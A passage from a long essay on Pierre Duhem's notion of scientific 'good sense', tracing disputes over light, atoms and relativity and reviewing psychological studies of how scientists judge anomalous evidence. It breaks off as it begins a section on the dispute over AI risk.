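By 1822 Fresnel's theory had the better record. It explained diffraction, the bending of light at edges, which Biot had observed poorly. It gave the colours of two crossed plates at any angle, where Biot could calculate them only for particular angles such as 45 degrees. Fresnel derived these results from a few principles, whereas Biot needed separate hypotheses for the different kinds of polarisation. Even Laplace's followers had begun to worry about how many motions they were attributing to the particles.

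But Biot had real arguments. He had measured how quartz rotates the polarisation of each colour and found the law that relates the rotation to the thickness of the crystal. Fresnel did not apply the wave theory to this effect until 1823. Fresnel also took the ether to be a fluid, and Biot pointed out that the waves had to vibrate across the direction of the ray, which the mechanics of fluids did not allow. In 1824 Biot complained that Fresnel had worked out the complicated properties of his waves from the observations instead of deducing them from mechanics. Duhem later made the same charge against Biot, that he had patched his theory to fit the facts. Fresnel thought the chief merit of a theory was that it could predict the laws of phenomena.

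The best-known episode is the Academy's prize of 1819. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges and a follower of Laplace, deduced from Fresnel's theory that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This seemed absurd, but Arago looked for the spot and found it. Some accounts say that the whole Academy then adopted the wave theory. Other historians call this an embellishment. The Académie des sciences cites Dominique Pestre, who follows John Worrall in saying that Poisson admired the mathematics of Fresnel's theory but was not really convinced that Newton's optics should be abandoned.

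Poisson need not have been unreasonable. Suppose one fair physicist starts with odds of four to one in favour of particles and another with odds of twenty to one. Both think each of Fresnel's three main successes was three times as likely if light is a wave as if it is made of particles, so together the successes multiply the odds for waves by 27. The first physicist now gives the wave theory about an 87 per cent chance and the second about 57 per cent. Both should want people to work on waves, but only the first has much reason to think the question nearly settled.

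Herschel's survey is evidence that a well-informed person could still hesitate at the end of the decade. He asked readers to see how many complicated phenomena the wave theory explained perfectly before condemning it for the facts that seemed to contradict it. According to Leclercq, physicists around 1830 were still pointing out the failings of both theories.

It is hard to give a year by which most physicists had accepted the wave theory. William Whewell, who wrote a history of science while some of the participants were still alive, called the controversy between Biot and Arago over mobile polarisation, which peaked in 1821, "the last struggle". *Revival of the Wave Theory of Light in the Early Nineteenth Century* puts the rise of the wave theory in the first three decades of the century. But the Académie des sciences says that supporters of the particle theory remained active after 1819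 and that Arago still saw an argument to settle in 1838. These dates are compatible if the leading researchers changed their minds first and others followed over the next two decades. On any of them, the wave theory had gained most of its support before Foucault's mirror experiment.

### Whether Foucault's experiment changed Biot's mind

Biot had stopped defending the emission theory in research papers long before 1850. Leclercq finds that Biot read no paper on optics to the Academy between 1819 and 1832, and published none on light in the *Annales de chimie et de physique*, a leading journal, between 1821 and 1833. When he returned to the subject, he studied how liquids and crystals rotate polarised light and used the effect to investigate chemical structure. He no longer tried to derive his results from the motions of particles, although he still thought of light as material.

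Biot made the corrections and accessory hypotheses that Duhem describes mainly in the decade after 1812, and he stopped adding them almost thirty years before the experiment that supposedly made him stop. Leclercq's detailed study ends in 1822 and does not establish whether Biot changed his opinion in 1850, when he was seventy-six. Duhem cites no letter or paper in which he did. Duhem may be right that Biot fell silent after Foucault's result, but Biot had not argued the case in a research paper for decades, so this would have been only a small change.

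The reasons for Biot's earlier silence are not clear either. Fresnel's successes must have played a part. But in November 1822 Biot also lost the election for permanent secretary of the Academy to Joseph Fourier by 38 votes to 10, and in the following years he hardly attended its meetings. A physicist may stop defending a theory because he sees that it is failing or because he is hurt and tired of arguing, and from outside both look like good sense.

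The chronology does agree with one part of Duhem's account. Biot stopped working on the emission theory but still believed that light was material, which fits Shaw's reading of good sense as a guide to abandoning work, not belief. In 1821 Biot had already written that he would not be surprised if someone discovered that the colours had a cause other than swinging particles, because his formulas for them would still hold. This agrees with Duhem's view that theories should represent laws, not uncover hidden mechanisms.

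Biot's record outside optics is mixed. In 1803 the government sent him to investigate reports that stones had fallen from the sky at L'Aigle in Normandy. Many educated people considered such stories superstition, but Biot questioned witnesses, compared the stones with the local ground and reported that the fall was real, which persuaded French scientists to accept meteorites. In the 1820s he resisted André-Marie Ampère's theory of electric currents and tried to explain the same effects with magnetic fluids. He judged well when the question depended on evidence he could collect, but poorly in optics and electricity, where he was defending his conviction that all forces should resemble gravity.

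### Duhem against Berthelot

Duhem's own first verdict was a good one. In 1884, while still a student, he presented a doctoral thesis that contradicted the principle of maximum work, the claim of the powerful chemist Marcelin Berthelot that chemical changes tend of their own accord to produce as much heat as possible. Some changes do the opposite. Ammonium nitrate dissolves readily in water and makes it colder. Duhem used a quantity called the thermodynamic potential, which falls in any change that happens by itself. For a change at constant temperature and pressure, the modern formula is:

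ΔG = ΔH − TΔS

Here ΔG is the change in the potential, ΔH the heat absorbed, T the absolute temperature and ΔS the change in entropy, which roughly measures how far energy and matter have spread out. When a mole of ammonium nitrate (80 grams) dissolves at room temperature, it absorbs about 26 kilojoules, but TΔS is about 32, so the potential falls by about 6. Berthelot's principle uses only ΔH, so it gives the wrong answer.

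The examiners rejected Duhem's thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the decision was probably political, since the chairman, Gabriel Lippmann, was a friend of Berthelot's. Berthelot reportedly said that the young man would never teach in Paris, and Duhem never did. Anyone who had taken the established scientists' verdict as good sense would have sided with the wrong party.

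Much of Duhem's thermodynamics is still in use. The Gibbs–Duhem equation concerns the chemical potential of each substance in a mixture, which is the amount by which a little more of that substance raises the total potential. For two substances at constant temperature and pressure, it reads:

x₁dμ₁ + x₂dμ₂ = 0

Here x₁ and x₂ are the proportions of the two substances, and dμ₁ and dμ₂ are small changes in their chemical potentials as the proportions change. If a quarter of the molecules are alcohol and three quarters are water, a small change in the proportions that raises the alcohol's potential by 3 units lowers the water's by 1. A chemist can measure one and calculate the other, or measure both and check whether the data are consistent. Duhem also gave a general proof of Josiah Willard Gibbs's phase rule, which gives the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that one can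 vary independently while phases such as ice, water and steam remain together. He was among the first to see the importance of Gibbs's work, which he examined in detail in 1887.

None of these results depends on what matter is made of. This helps explain why Duhem thought all of physics and chemistry could follow from thermodynamics and saw no need for atoms. *Two Cheers For Anti-Atomism* argues that philosophers have misread his writings on method because they ignored this work, especially his care in giving "temperature" and "entropy" a reliable range of application.

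### Atoms

Duhem opposed atomic theories all his life, but he entered university firmly believing in mechanical explanation under the influence of a schoolteacher he admired. He had therefore already abandoned one view of physics before he settled on his own.

One of Duhem's arguments concerned the law of multiple proportions, a main support of chemical atomism. The law says that when the same elements form several compounds, their masses stand in ratios of whole numbers. John Dalton, who proposed the atomic theory in the 1800s, could explain this by saying that compounds contain whole numbers of atoms. Duhem replied that no analysis could refute the law taken by itself, because measurements are always approximate and one can find whole numbers that match any measured ratio as closely as one likes. He argued that only chemical theory as a whole could be tested against the facts.

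He was right about the law as he stated it, but chemists were impressed because the whole numbers were small. Carbon dioxide has twice as much oxygen for each gram of carbon as carbon monoxide has. Suppose that such ratios could fall anywhere between 1 and 4, and that chemists measure them to within 0.01. The chance that a ratio will match a whole number or a half is then 4 per cent, and the chance that three unrelated ratios will all do so is about one in 16,000. So the evidence favoured atoms, even if it could not prove that they exist.

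Scholars disagree about why Duhem continued to reject atomism. Critics blame his philosophy, on which a theory only classifies experimental laws. Others reply that atomic theories were in poor shape at the beginning of the twentieth century, which would make his rejection of them ordinary scientific caution. Coko, in *Epistemology of a believing historian*, finds difficulties in both explanations. In an earlier version, *Epistemology of a Believer*, Coko argues that Duhem's philosophy of physics left no room for belief in unobservable atoms, even though he was not a positivist, an instrumentalist or a conventionalist, and that his resistance in his last years is mainly explained by his arguments from history. Duhem thought that the equations of good theories are kept by their successors, while the accompanying pictures of hidden reality are discarded.

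Fresnel's theory is a good example of this. His ether had as much predictive success as any hidden entity could have, yet physicists eventually gave it up while keeping his formulas. Someone who knew that history had a reason to distrust atoms even when calculations based on them succeeded. Duhem also made no exception for chemists who used atoms only to describe chemical structure and took no position on physical particles. Needham (2017), in *Was Duhem Justified in not Distinguishing Between Physical and Chemical Atomism?*, argues that Duhem had good systematic reasons for this.

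The evidence changed, however, when Jean Perrin began in 1908 to count tiny grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, suspended in water. If water consists of moving molecules, they will constantly jostle the grains and keep them from all settling at the bottom. The grains should thin out with height as the atmosphere does:

n = n₀ e^(−Nmgh/RT)

In this formula n₀ is the number of grains at the bottom of the layer and n the number at height h, m is the mass of a grain less the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration of gravity, R the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and N the number of molecules in a mole. Perrin could measure everything except N. In one series, at heights of 5, 35, 65 and 95 thousandths of a millimetre, he counted grains in the proportions 100, 47, 23 and 12. The number roughly halves every 30 thousandths of a millimetre, which gives N as about 7 × 10²³. The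 modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

Einstein had derived a different formula in 1905 for how far a grain should wander in a given time, and when Perrin measured that distance he got nearly the same N. So did physicists who worked from radioactivity or from the blue of the sky. This agreement, a kind of support the ether never had, is the best answer to Duhem's problem in this episode. Each method needs its own auxiliary hypotheses, such as those about the viscosity of water or the scattering of sunlight. If there were no molecules, all these unconnected assumptions would have to be wrong in just the ways that produce nearly the same number.

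The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who like Duhem had wanted to base physics on energy, announced in 1909 that the experiments had convinced him. Duhem did not change his mind. In the preface to the 1914 edition of his book, he wrote that the new atomists believed their hypotheses let them see the inner structure of matter as if through an extraordinary microscope. He saw the hypotheses only as models.

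By his own standard, Duhem's continued rejection of atoms was a mistake. Einstein's formula was a successful novel prediction, which Duhem considered the best sign of a natural classification. He might have answered that he could accept the formulas as part of that classification without accepting the particles. But he also expected physicists to reduce the subject to thermodynamics. In thermodynamics, a liquid left to itself settles into equilibrium and stays there, whereas Perrin's grains never stop moving. The statistical theory of molecules accounted for this motion. Duhem had written that Biot would have lacked good sense if he had resisted any longer after Foucault's experiment, and one could say the same of Duhem after Perrin's work.

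### Maxwell and relativity

In a 1902 book on Maxwell's electrical theories, Duhem accused him of contradicting himself. One of his objections concerned the elastic medium that Maxwell had imagined in the early 1860s to carry electric and magnetic forces. Maxwell calculated that waves in this medium would travel at about 310,000 kilometres per second, close to the measured speed of light. Duhem pointed out that by the usual formula for elastic waves the speed should be smaller by a factor of √2, or about 220,000 kilometres per second. Historians have since argued over whether Maxwell could justify his calculation. This was a serious objection to the model, but by 1865 Maxwell had derived the speed from his equations without using the model.

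Duhem allowed that light might be an electrical disturbance, but he preferred to derive the idea from Hermann von Helmholtz's theory, which started from older laws of electricity and gave Maxwell's equations as a limiting case. When Heinrich Hertz, who discovered radio waves, said that Maxwell's theory was Maxwell's system of equations, Duhem took this as an order to accept conclusions without reasons. Most physicists sided with Hertz and found that the equations worked. Duhem's taste for logical order led him to find a real gap in Maxwell's reasoning, but also to prefer a less fruitful theory.

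Duhem's attack on relativity in his 1915 essay on German science relies directly on common sense. He said that the principle of relativity upset every common-sense intuition about space and time, and that German physicists, instead of distrusting it for this reason, welcomed the chance to tear down mechanics and deduce a new physics from a postulate. The limit on speed particularly troubled him. He thought common sense could accept a discovery that no available force can make a body outrun light, but he complained that, for a follower of Einstein, speaking of a greater speed contradicted the definition of time.

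This was not merely prejudice. In 1915 Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which kept the ether and ordinary time, agreed with the same experiments as Einstein's theory of 1905, so a physicist could reasonably prefer it. Walter Kaufmann had also measured the paths of fast electrons in 1906, and his results disagreed with Einstein's prediction and favoured a rival theory. Einstein replied the next year that the rival theories seemed improbable to him because their assumptions about the electron were not part of a system that covered a wider range of phenomena. He was using good sense, as Duhem meant it, to keep his theory despite an unfavourable experiment. Later measurements supported Einstein.

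Duhem's appeal to common sense is also weak by his own account, since he had admitted in 1906 that its observations lack precision. Our sense that time is the same for everyone comes from experience of slow movements. According to relativity, a clock on a train travelling at 30 metres per second falls behind a station clock by about 18 trillionths of a second in an hour. No one could have noticed this, so everyday experience is no evidence against relativity. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity later in 1915, and Duhem died in September 1916, before astronomers tested the new theory during the eclipse of 1919.

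### How far a few verdicts can be counted

In the four disputes, Duhem was right about Berthelot, wrong about atoms and relativity, and half right about Maxwell. A physicist who judges correctly 80 per cent of the time has about a 3 per cent chance of getting at most one of four right, and about an 18 per cent chance of getting at most two right. How damaging the record looks therefore depends on whether Maxwell counts for Duhem or against him, which is a matter of opinion.

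The calculation also assumes that the four verdicts are independent. Duhem rejected atoms, Maxwell's way of working and relativity largely because he wanted physics to grow continuously out of established principles. Biot similarly fell behind in both optics and electricity because he wanted to explain them by forces like gravity. If one conviction produced Duhem's three errors, they are closer to one mistake than to three. This partly excuses him, but a physicist whose good sense includes such a conviction cannot easily use that good sense to correct it.

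We also can't estimate how often good sense succeeds from Biot's and Duhem's most famous disputes, because of how the cases were selected. Duhem picked Biot because the story illustrated his point. Historians remember Duhem's views on atoms and relativity because they turned out so badly, and nobody keeps a list of the times he correctly suspected a thermometer or dropped an idea that was leading nowhere. He published more than 350 works and must have made thousands of such decisions.

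A few cases can, however, refute a general claim. Duhem thought that studying the history of physics trained a physicist's judgement, and Shaw makes such training a condition of a community's good sense. Few physicists have known that history better than Duhem, who wrote many volumes on it and opened up the study of medieval science, yet he wrongly rejected atoms for reasons he drew from it.

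## Studies that test scientists' judgement

Duhem thought that scientists can often tell which hypothesis to abandon, that vanity and interest cloud this ability, and that a physicist can sharpen it. Psychologists and economists have collected evidence on related questions. They have recorded what scientists do when a result surprises them, tested whether scientists judge evidence more favourably when they agree with it, and measured how often researchers correctly predict which findings will hold up. In most of these studies, the task was easier than the one Duhem described or different from it, so the results are evidence about good sense only to the extent that the task resembles a choice between assumptions.

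### Unexpected results in the laboratory

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar came closest to watching scientists face Duhem's problem. In *How scientists think*, he describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He concentrated on the weekly meetings where a scientist presented new results to the rest of the laboratory. He taped them rather than rely on interviews, because the scientists often could not remember how their own ideas had developed.

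In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Dunbar and colleagues (2004) analysed twelve of these meetings, four from each of three laboratories. The scientists reported 417 results, of which 223 (53 per cent) went against their predictions. When a result agreed with the prediction, they usually went straight on to the next experiment. When it disagreed, they looked for a cause. They blamed the method, for example a wrong incubation temperature, in 196 of the 223 cases and offered a theoretical explanation in the other 27.

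In Duhem's terms, the scientists nearly always blamed an auxiliary hypothesis first. They then followed up 154 of the 223 surprising results, and 84 recurred. They explained 51 of these theoretically and only 33 methodologically, so the share of theoretical explanations rose from 12 per cent to 61 per cent.

These scientists were cautious at first and bolder later, whereas Duhem's cautious physicist and his bold one were two different people. They told the interviewers that they began cautiously because they knew that faulty methods cause a great many odd results. A calculation with invented numbers shows that this is a good reason. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 12 per cent chance that a surprise comes from a mistake in the theory and an 88 per cent chance that it comes from a faulty method. The surprise has a 90 per cent chance of recurring if the theory is mistaken, but only a 30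 per cent chance if the method was at fault. After one recurrence the chance that the theory is mistaken rises to 29 per cent, after two to 55 per cent and after three to 79 per cent. A scientist who followed this calculation would defend the theory once or twice and then change it, without any special faculty for sensing when to do so.

The scientists' first judgements do look somewhat too cautious. Even if none of the 69 surprises they did not follow up had anything to do with theory, the 51 they later attributed to theory make up 23 per cent of all 223, about twice the share they had first attributed to it. But Fugelsang and colleagues counted what the scientists blamed, whether or not they were right. A contaminated chemical can spoil every repetition of an experiment, and if a scientist then wrongly revises the theory, the count includes this as a theoretical explanation.

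Dunbar's own analysis of four meetings in one laboratory gives a more favourable picture. Of 70 findings, 22 were expected, 18 were unexpected, and 30 came from exploratory experiments for which nobody had made a prediction. The group discussed the expected findings in 23 exchanges, about one for each, and the unexpected findings in 176, about ten for each. Ten of the 18 unexpected findings contradicted the scientist's hypothesis, and eight of those ten led to new hypotheses. Dunbar found little attempt to explain the unexpected findings away.

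Dunbar's finding appears to conflict with the 196 cases in which scientists blamed the method. Part of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted, since a group can discuss a result at length and still conclude that somebody used the wrong temperature. The samples also differ greatly in size, and Dunbar chose this laboratory because it had produced many findings of both sorts. The larger count is the better guide to what scientists blame, and Dunbar's is useful evidence that they don't ignore surprising results.

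Dunbar also found that, early in a project, scientists ignored surprising results that conflicted only with an auxiliary hypothesis they had adopted to make the experiment work, but concentrated on those that conflicted with a central assumption of the field. Late in a project they attended to both. Ignoring the first kind early on is a sensible use of time, since a scientist who has just begun can easily replace an auxiliary hypothesis.

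At one meeting that Dunbar taped, scientists gave up a central assumption. A researcher had studied two diseases, one of the heart and one of the joints, each caused by its own type of immune cell. Everyone had assumed that a single mechanism both took the cells to their organ and started the disease there, but he found both types of cell in both organs. During the meeting, his colleagues proposed that one mechanism lets the cells in and another starts the disease, and they revised their account of a whole class of illnesses. Dunbar asked the researcher several times, between one week and nine months later, how the discovery had happened. He never recalled the comparisons that had led to it or his colleagues' part in it.

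His forgetting is a reason to be wary of scientists' own accounts of their good judgement. The meeting also supports the view that good sense belongs partly to a group. At another meeting, a scientist drew eleven general conclusions from five sets of findings, and his colleagues narrowed, widened, replaced or rejected seven of them.

Molecular biologists, however, have an advantage over Duhem's physicist. They can repeat an experiment, change one condition and run a control that should give a known result. In Duhem's comparison, they are more often like the watchmaker, who can examine each part separately, than the doctor, who must diagnose from symptoms of the whole body. The theories at stake in Dunbar's laboratories were also mostly models of how particular genes work, not principles that support a whole science. Dunbar studied only laboratories with excellent reputations, so we can't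 tell from his recordings whether less successful scientists handle surprises differently.

### The range of responses to an anomaly

Duhem's two physicists either repair a theory or overturn it, but scientists have other options. *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (Chinn and Brewer, 1992) lists seven responses, with an example of each from the history of science.

| Response | What the scientist does | Historical example |
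|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | Takes no notice of the data | Aristotle, Bacon and Descartes wrote that hot water freezes faster than cold. Scientists dropped the subject after thermodynamics developed, until a Tanzanian school student rediscovered the effect. |
| Rejection | Gives a reason for thinking the data wrong | Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft attacked each other's methods in their dispute over the charge of the electron. |
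| Exclusion | Denies that the theory has to cover the data | Most nineteenth-century theorists treated Brownian motion, the jostling of tiny grains in a liquid, as a problem for some other field. |
| Abeyance | Accepts the data and expects the theory to explain them later | Ampère left one of his own experiments unexplained for more than two years. |
| Reinterpretation | Explains the data without changing the theory | Some scientists said that the iridium in a layer of clay, which Alvarez attributed to a meteor, had seeped down from the limestone above. |
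| Peripheral change | Changes an auxiliary hypothesis | An opponent of Galileo saw mountains on the moon but said that a transparent crystal sphere enclosed them. |
| Theory change | Gives up a core hypothesis | Almost all chemists dropped phlogiston for Lavoisier's oxygen theory. |

In *An Empirical Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, Chinn and Brewer (1998) added an eighth response to the taxonomy, in which a person says they are unsure whether the data are valid.

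Chinn and Brewer's list corrects Duhem's picture in two ways. Duhem assumed that the prediction really had failed, but a scientist can reject the data, as Fresnel did when he found that Biot had missed part of a phenomenon. A scientist can also put off choosing which hypothesis to abandon. Ampère could go on developing his theory without deciding what was wrong, and much of what later looks like wise judgement may be leaving an anomaly alone until more evidence arrives. Chinn and Brewer's examples show that scientists have made each response, but not how often, or how often each one was right. Other historical studies don't settle this either, and Trickett, Trafton and Schunn call the results of those studies mixed. Some famous scientists made discoveries by pursuing surprises, while Michael Faraday, in the psychologist Ryan Tweney's account, did well by looking first for confirmation and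 only later for evidence against his own ideas.

Chinn and Brewer also ran an experiment with 54 undergraduates on the theory that a meteor caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period. Some students read five pages with many kinds of evidence for the theory, and others read only about the iridium evidence. All of them then read two pieces of contrary evidence and a rival theory that blamed volcanoes. Students who had read the long text still rated the meteor theory higher, by 7.2 to 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, while those who had read the short one rated the volcano theory higher, by 6.1 to 4.5.

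This difference is reasonable, since a theory with broad support should survive an objection that would justify abandoning a weaker one. The students' handling of the evidence is less reassuring. They rejected it as invalid more than half the time however much support the theory had, in 27 of 47 responses after the long text and 25 of 46 after the short one. They changed their theory in 23 per cent of responses after the long text and 39 per cent after the short one, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in ten.

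Chinn and Brewer had also put information in some texts that would help students reject or reinterpret the contrary evidence. Almost none of the students used it. They relied on what they already knew, objecting for example that a small laboratory model cannot represent the earth. This result fits Duhem's view that good sense draws on many considerations a person has absorbed over time. But the students had no research experience and no reputation at stake. In *Scientists' Responses to Anomalous Data*, Brewer and Chinn (1994) acknowledge that much of the research in this area uses undergraduates and children, and they name Dunbar's work as an exception.

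Fugelsang and colleagues tried to reproduce the laboratory pattern with 32 volunteers, who judged whether a red pill made patients happy. The volunteers read that the pill acted on a brain chemical linked to mood, that it only stopped some bacteria from growing, or that nobody knew what it contained. They then saw 40 patients' results and rated the pill from 1 to 5 after every ten. The rate of happiness was higher with the red pill than with a blue one, by 70 percentage points in the strong data and 30 in the weak data. Volunteers rated the pill about two points higher on strong data than on weak when its mechanism was believable, but only 1.3 points higher when it was unbelievable, because they discounted the strong data. After 40 patients, the difference between these gaps was no longer statistically significant.

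So people with nothing to gain also resist data that do not fit their expectations, and change their minds as the data accumulate. This weakens Duhem's explanation of slow reform. Vanity may slow a scientist further, but some delay comes from expectations alone.

### Prior beliefs and the quality of evidence

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested something close to Duhem's complaint that vain physicists favour their own theories. He ran a laboratory experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences, then surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. In both studies, participants rated research reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their existing beliefs.

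According to a blogger's summary, ersby's *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler studied the controversy over extrasensory perception by sending 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics each a report of an invented telepathy experiment. About 74 parapsychologists (38 per cent) and 39 sceptics (30 per cent) replied. The reports described either good or poor methods and gave either a positive or a negative result. Sceptics favoured the results they agreed with somewhat more than parapsychologists did, though the difference was only marginally significant.

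Koehler's design isolates the effect of belief well, because he could attach opposite results to the same methods. It is harder to say whether the effect is a fault. Suppose that half of all telepathy experiments have a hidden flaw, and that a flawed experiment is equally likely to come out positive or negative, while a sound one gives the correct answer 95 per cent of the time. A sceptic who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that telepathy is real should conclude that the experiment had only an 11 per cent chance of being sound if the result was positive, but a 65 per cent chance if it was negative. A convinced parapsychologist should conclude the opposite, and both would be reasoning correctly from their prior beliefs.

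This defence applies only to flaws that the reader cannot see. If two reports describe the same way of choosing targets at random and the same precautions against cheating, a reader who praises these methods in one report and criticises them in the other is making the mistake that Duhem described. A scientist can guard against it by judging the method before looking at the result.

A further difficulty for Duhem is that most scientists think the sceptics are right about telepathy, yet the sceptics were, if anything, the less even-handed group. A group can therefore be right about the main hypothesis without being impartial in rating individual studies, and evidence of either is only weak evidence of the other.

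Training does not seem to remove the effect. Doebel and Hassani's (2023) conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, reports that people's beliefs about a hypothesis influenced how they rated invented findings, especially among psychological scientists. Undergraduates and scientists both recognised weak results from studies that only measured correlations, but only the scientists, who were graduate students and faculty, recognised weak results from experiments.

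Rating a report is only one part of the judgement Duhem described. A physicist also has to decide what to do about a result he accepts, and he is usually judging his own theory, not an invented study sent to him by post. The bias could be larger when his career is at stake, or smaller when colleagues are there to object, as they were in Dunbar's laboratories.

### When a leading scientist dies

Duhem said that a dispute ends when one side sees that it has lost. The physicist Max Planck suggested instead that it ends when the opponents of a new theory die and a generation grows up familiar with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a field in the life sciences after an eminent researcher dies early. Early deaths suit this study because, unlike retirements, they are seldom a response to the state of the field.

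After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published fewer articles in the field, while other scientists published markedly more. The newcomers drew on a different body of earlier research, and their articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. In an earlier version of the study, which covered the fields of 452 scientists, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that articles by non-collaborators rose by 8.6 per cent on average.

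Azoulay and colleagues conclude that star scientists tend to keep their commanding positions "a bit too long". They found that intellectual, social and resource barriers kept outsiders away, and that outsiders entered only fields less hostile to foreign ideas. This supports Duhem's suspicion that personal standing delays change, but he thought this happened because vanity corrupts the physicist's own judgement. A star with good judgement could still discourage outsiders, who may expect her former students to review their grant applications.

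The effect is also too indirect to show that anyone gave up a hypothesis too late. Outsiders may bring new questions without refuting the old answers, and a frequently cited article may be false. Azoulay and colleagues measured what scientists pursue, not what they accept. To decide between Duhem and Planck, a researcher would have to track whether the star's surviving allies changed their minds or merely published less.

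### Forecasting which findings will replicate

A good test of judgement needs predictions made before anyone knows the answer, and replication projects can supply them. Researchers in these projects repeat published experiments, usually with more participants, to see whether the findings recur. Before the results come in, other researchers can estimate in a survey how likely each finding is to hold, or trade in a prediction market, buying and selling a contract that pays, say, one dollar if the finding replicates and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 70 cents, the traders together give the finding about a 70 per cent chance.

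*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings. The markets predicted the outcome correctly for 73 per cent of the findings, counting a price above one half as a prediction of success, and the average survey answers did so for 66 per cent. Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, and survey answers had a correlation of 0.56. The information was evidently already in the researchers' opinions, and the betting added little.

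The blog post *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021), from Replication Index, separates the markets' predictions of success from their predictions of failure, and the full record follows by subtraction:

| | Replicated | Did not replicate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market predicted success | 47 | 25 | 72 |
| Market predicted failure | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Total | 50 | 53 | 103 |

The traders did better than someone who predicted failure every time, who would have been right about 51 per cent of the findings. But they were too trusting, expecting 72 findings to replicate when only 50 did. They correctly predicted the result for 94 per cent of the findings that replicated but only 53 per cent of those that did not. When they expected a failure, they were right nine times in ten.

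The philosophers who debated good sense did not have this sort of record. Fairweather argued that a reliable judge's verdict is itself evidence, and these results can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is. About half of these findings replicated. A market's prediction of success raises the chance that a finding will hold from about half to 65 per cent, and a prediction of failure lowers it to 10 per cent. In a field where 80 per cent of findings hold, equally skilled markets would raise the chance to 89 per cent or lower it to 31 per cent, so their predictions of failure would be wrong nearly a third of the time instead of one time in ten.

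The traders' record doesn't show that they had a special sense for weak findings. Gordon and colleagues also found that the p-values of the original results were related to whether they replicated. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect, and articles normally include it. A trader could do fairly well just by distrusting findings with p-values close to the usual limit of 0.05. To find out how much judgement adds, a researcher would have to compare the traders with a simple rule based on p-values and see which findings the traders got right and the rule got wrong.

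Forecasting a replication is also very different from choosing which assumption to drop. The trader only has to predict whether a result will recur, whereas Duhem's physicist already knows that the result has gone against him and has to explain why. A failed replication raises Duhem's problem again, because the original finding may have been false, or the second team may have used unsuitable materials or tested people of a different age. A trader can collect her winnings without having an opinion about which explanation is right. She is also judging other people's work, for money, and will learn the answer soon, whereas Duhem worried most about physicists who judge their own theories.

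### When intuition can be trusted

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether to trust experts who cannot fully explain their judgements. Daniel Kahneman came from a tradition that studies systematic errors, and Gary Klein from one that studies skilled people making decisions in their ordinary work. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they explored where they differed and concluded that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers on both sides now agree that expertise in decisions exists but develops only under specifiable conditions.

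Learning good judgement requires both regular patterns and feedback. A weather forecaster has both, because weather patterns repeat and she learns the next day whether it rained. Someone guessing lottery numbers gets equally prompt feedback but has nothing to learn, because the numbers follow no pattern. A doctor who never hears what happened to the patients she sent home may work with regular diseases but cannot discover which of her diagnoses were wrong.

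Dunbar's molecular biologists meet both conditions fairly well. Faults in method have recognisable signs, and surprises are frequent. The scientists discussed 223 surprises at the twelve meetings, almost 19 at each, so someone who attends forty similar meetings a year will hear about more than 700. They repeated or varied the experiment in most cases, so they often learned whether a surprise was real. Experienced members of such a laboratory therefore have ample opportunity to develop sound judgement about when to blame the method.

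The choice of which fundamental hypothesis to give up is very different, and may not be regular enough, since the anomalies of Uranus and Mercury looked alike to Leverrier. Duhem could answer that there are better signs, such as the number of repairs a theory has already needed. That is plausible, but testing it would require counting the theories that survived many repairs as well as those that collapsed.

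The greater problem is the lack of feedback. A physicist may have to judge a fundamental hypothesis only a few times in his life, and it can take decades to learn whether he was right. Leverrier died before anyone had explained Mercury's orbit. With so few cases, success is weak evidence of good judgement. A physicist who made eight such choices, each between two options, by tossing a coin would have a 14 per cent chance of getting at least six right. Among a thousand such physicists, about 145 would do this well, and each would have reason to think his judgement was sound.

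The number of cases also limits what an outside observer can find out. An observer would need about 150 independent choices to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a physicist who is right 60 per cent of the time from one who chooses at random. A laboratory could collect that many choices about faulty methods in a year, but no one could collect that many about the foundations of physics, where Duhem's own record contains four.

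Skill acquired in one of these settings may therefore not carry over to the other. A physicist who has learned from hundreds of cases to suspect his thermometer before his theory has a reliable habit, but he may well feel just as confident when he defends the ether or rejects atoms. An agent reliabilist would have to say that this habit justifies his beliefs in the laboratory but not necessarily those about fundamental hypotheses. This would also explain Biot's mixed record.

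Duhem's remedy was to study the history of physics, which offers more cases than a scientist meets in one lifetime. But readers of history usually know the ending, and it is easy to see signs that a theory was failing when one knows it was abandoned. History would give better practice if a teacher described a dispute as it stood at some date, disguised the names, and had students commit to a judgement before hearing what happened. Their scores would then show whether they were learning. They would still run short of suitable cases, and they could not be sure that the signs that were reliable in the nineteenth century would be reliable in a dispute of their own time.

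## Whether good sense can settle a present dispute about AI risk

A present dispute is a harder test of good sense than the old disputes over light and atoms, because nobody knows how it will end. In the dispute over AI risk, some researchers think that an AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone, while others put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at about one in a thousand. One part of this dispute is unusually well documented, because one side published its argument years before the evidence arrived.

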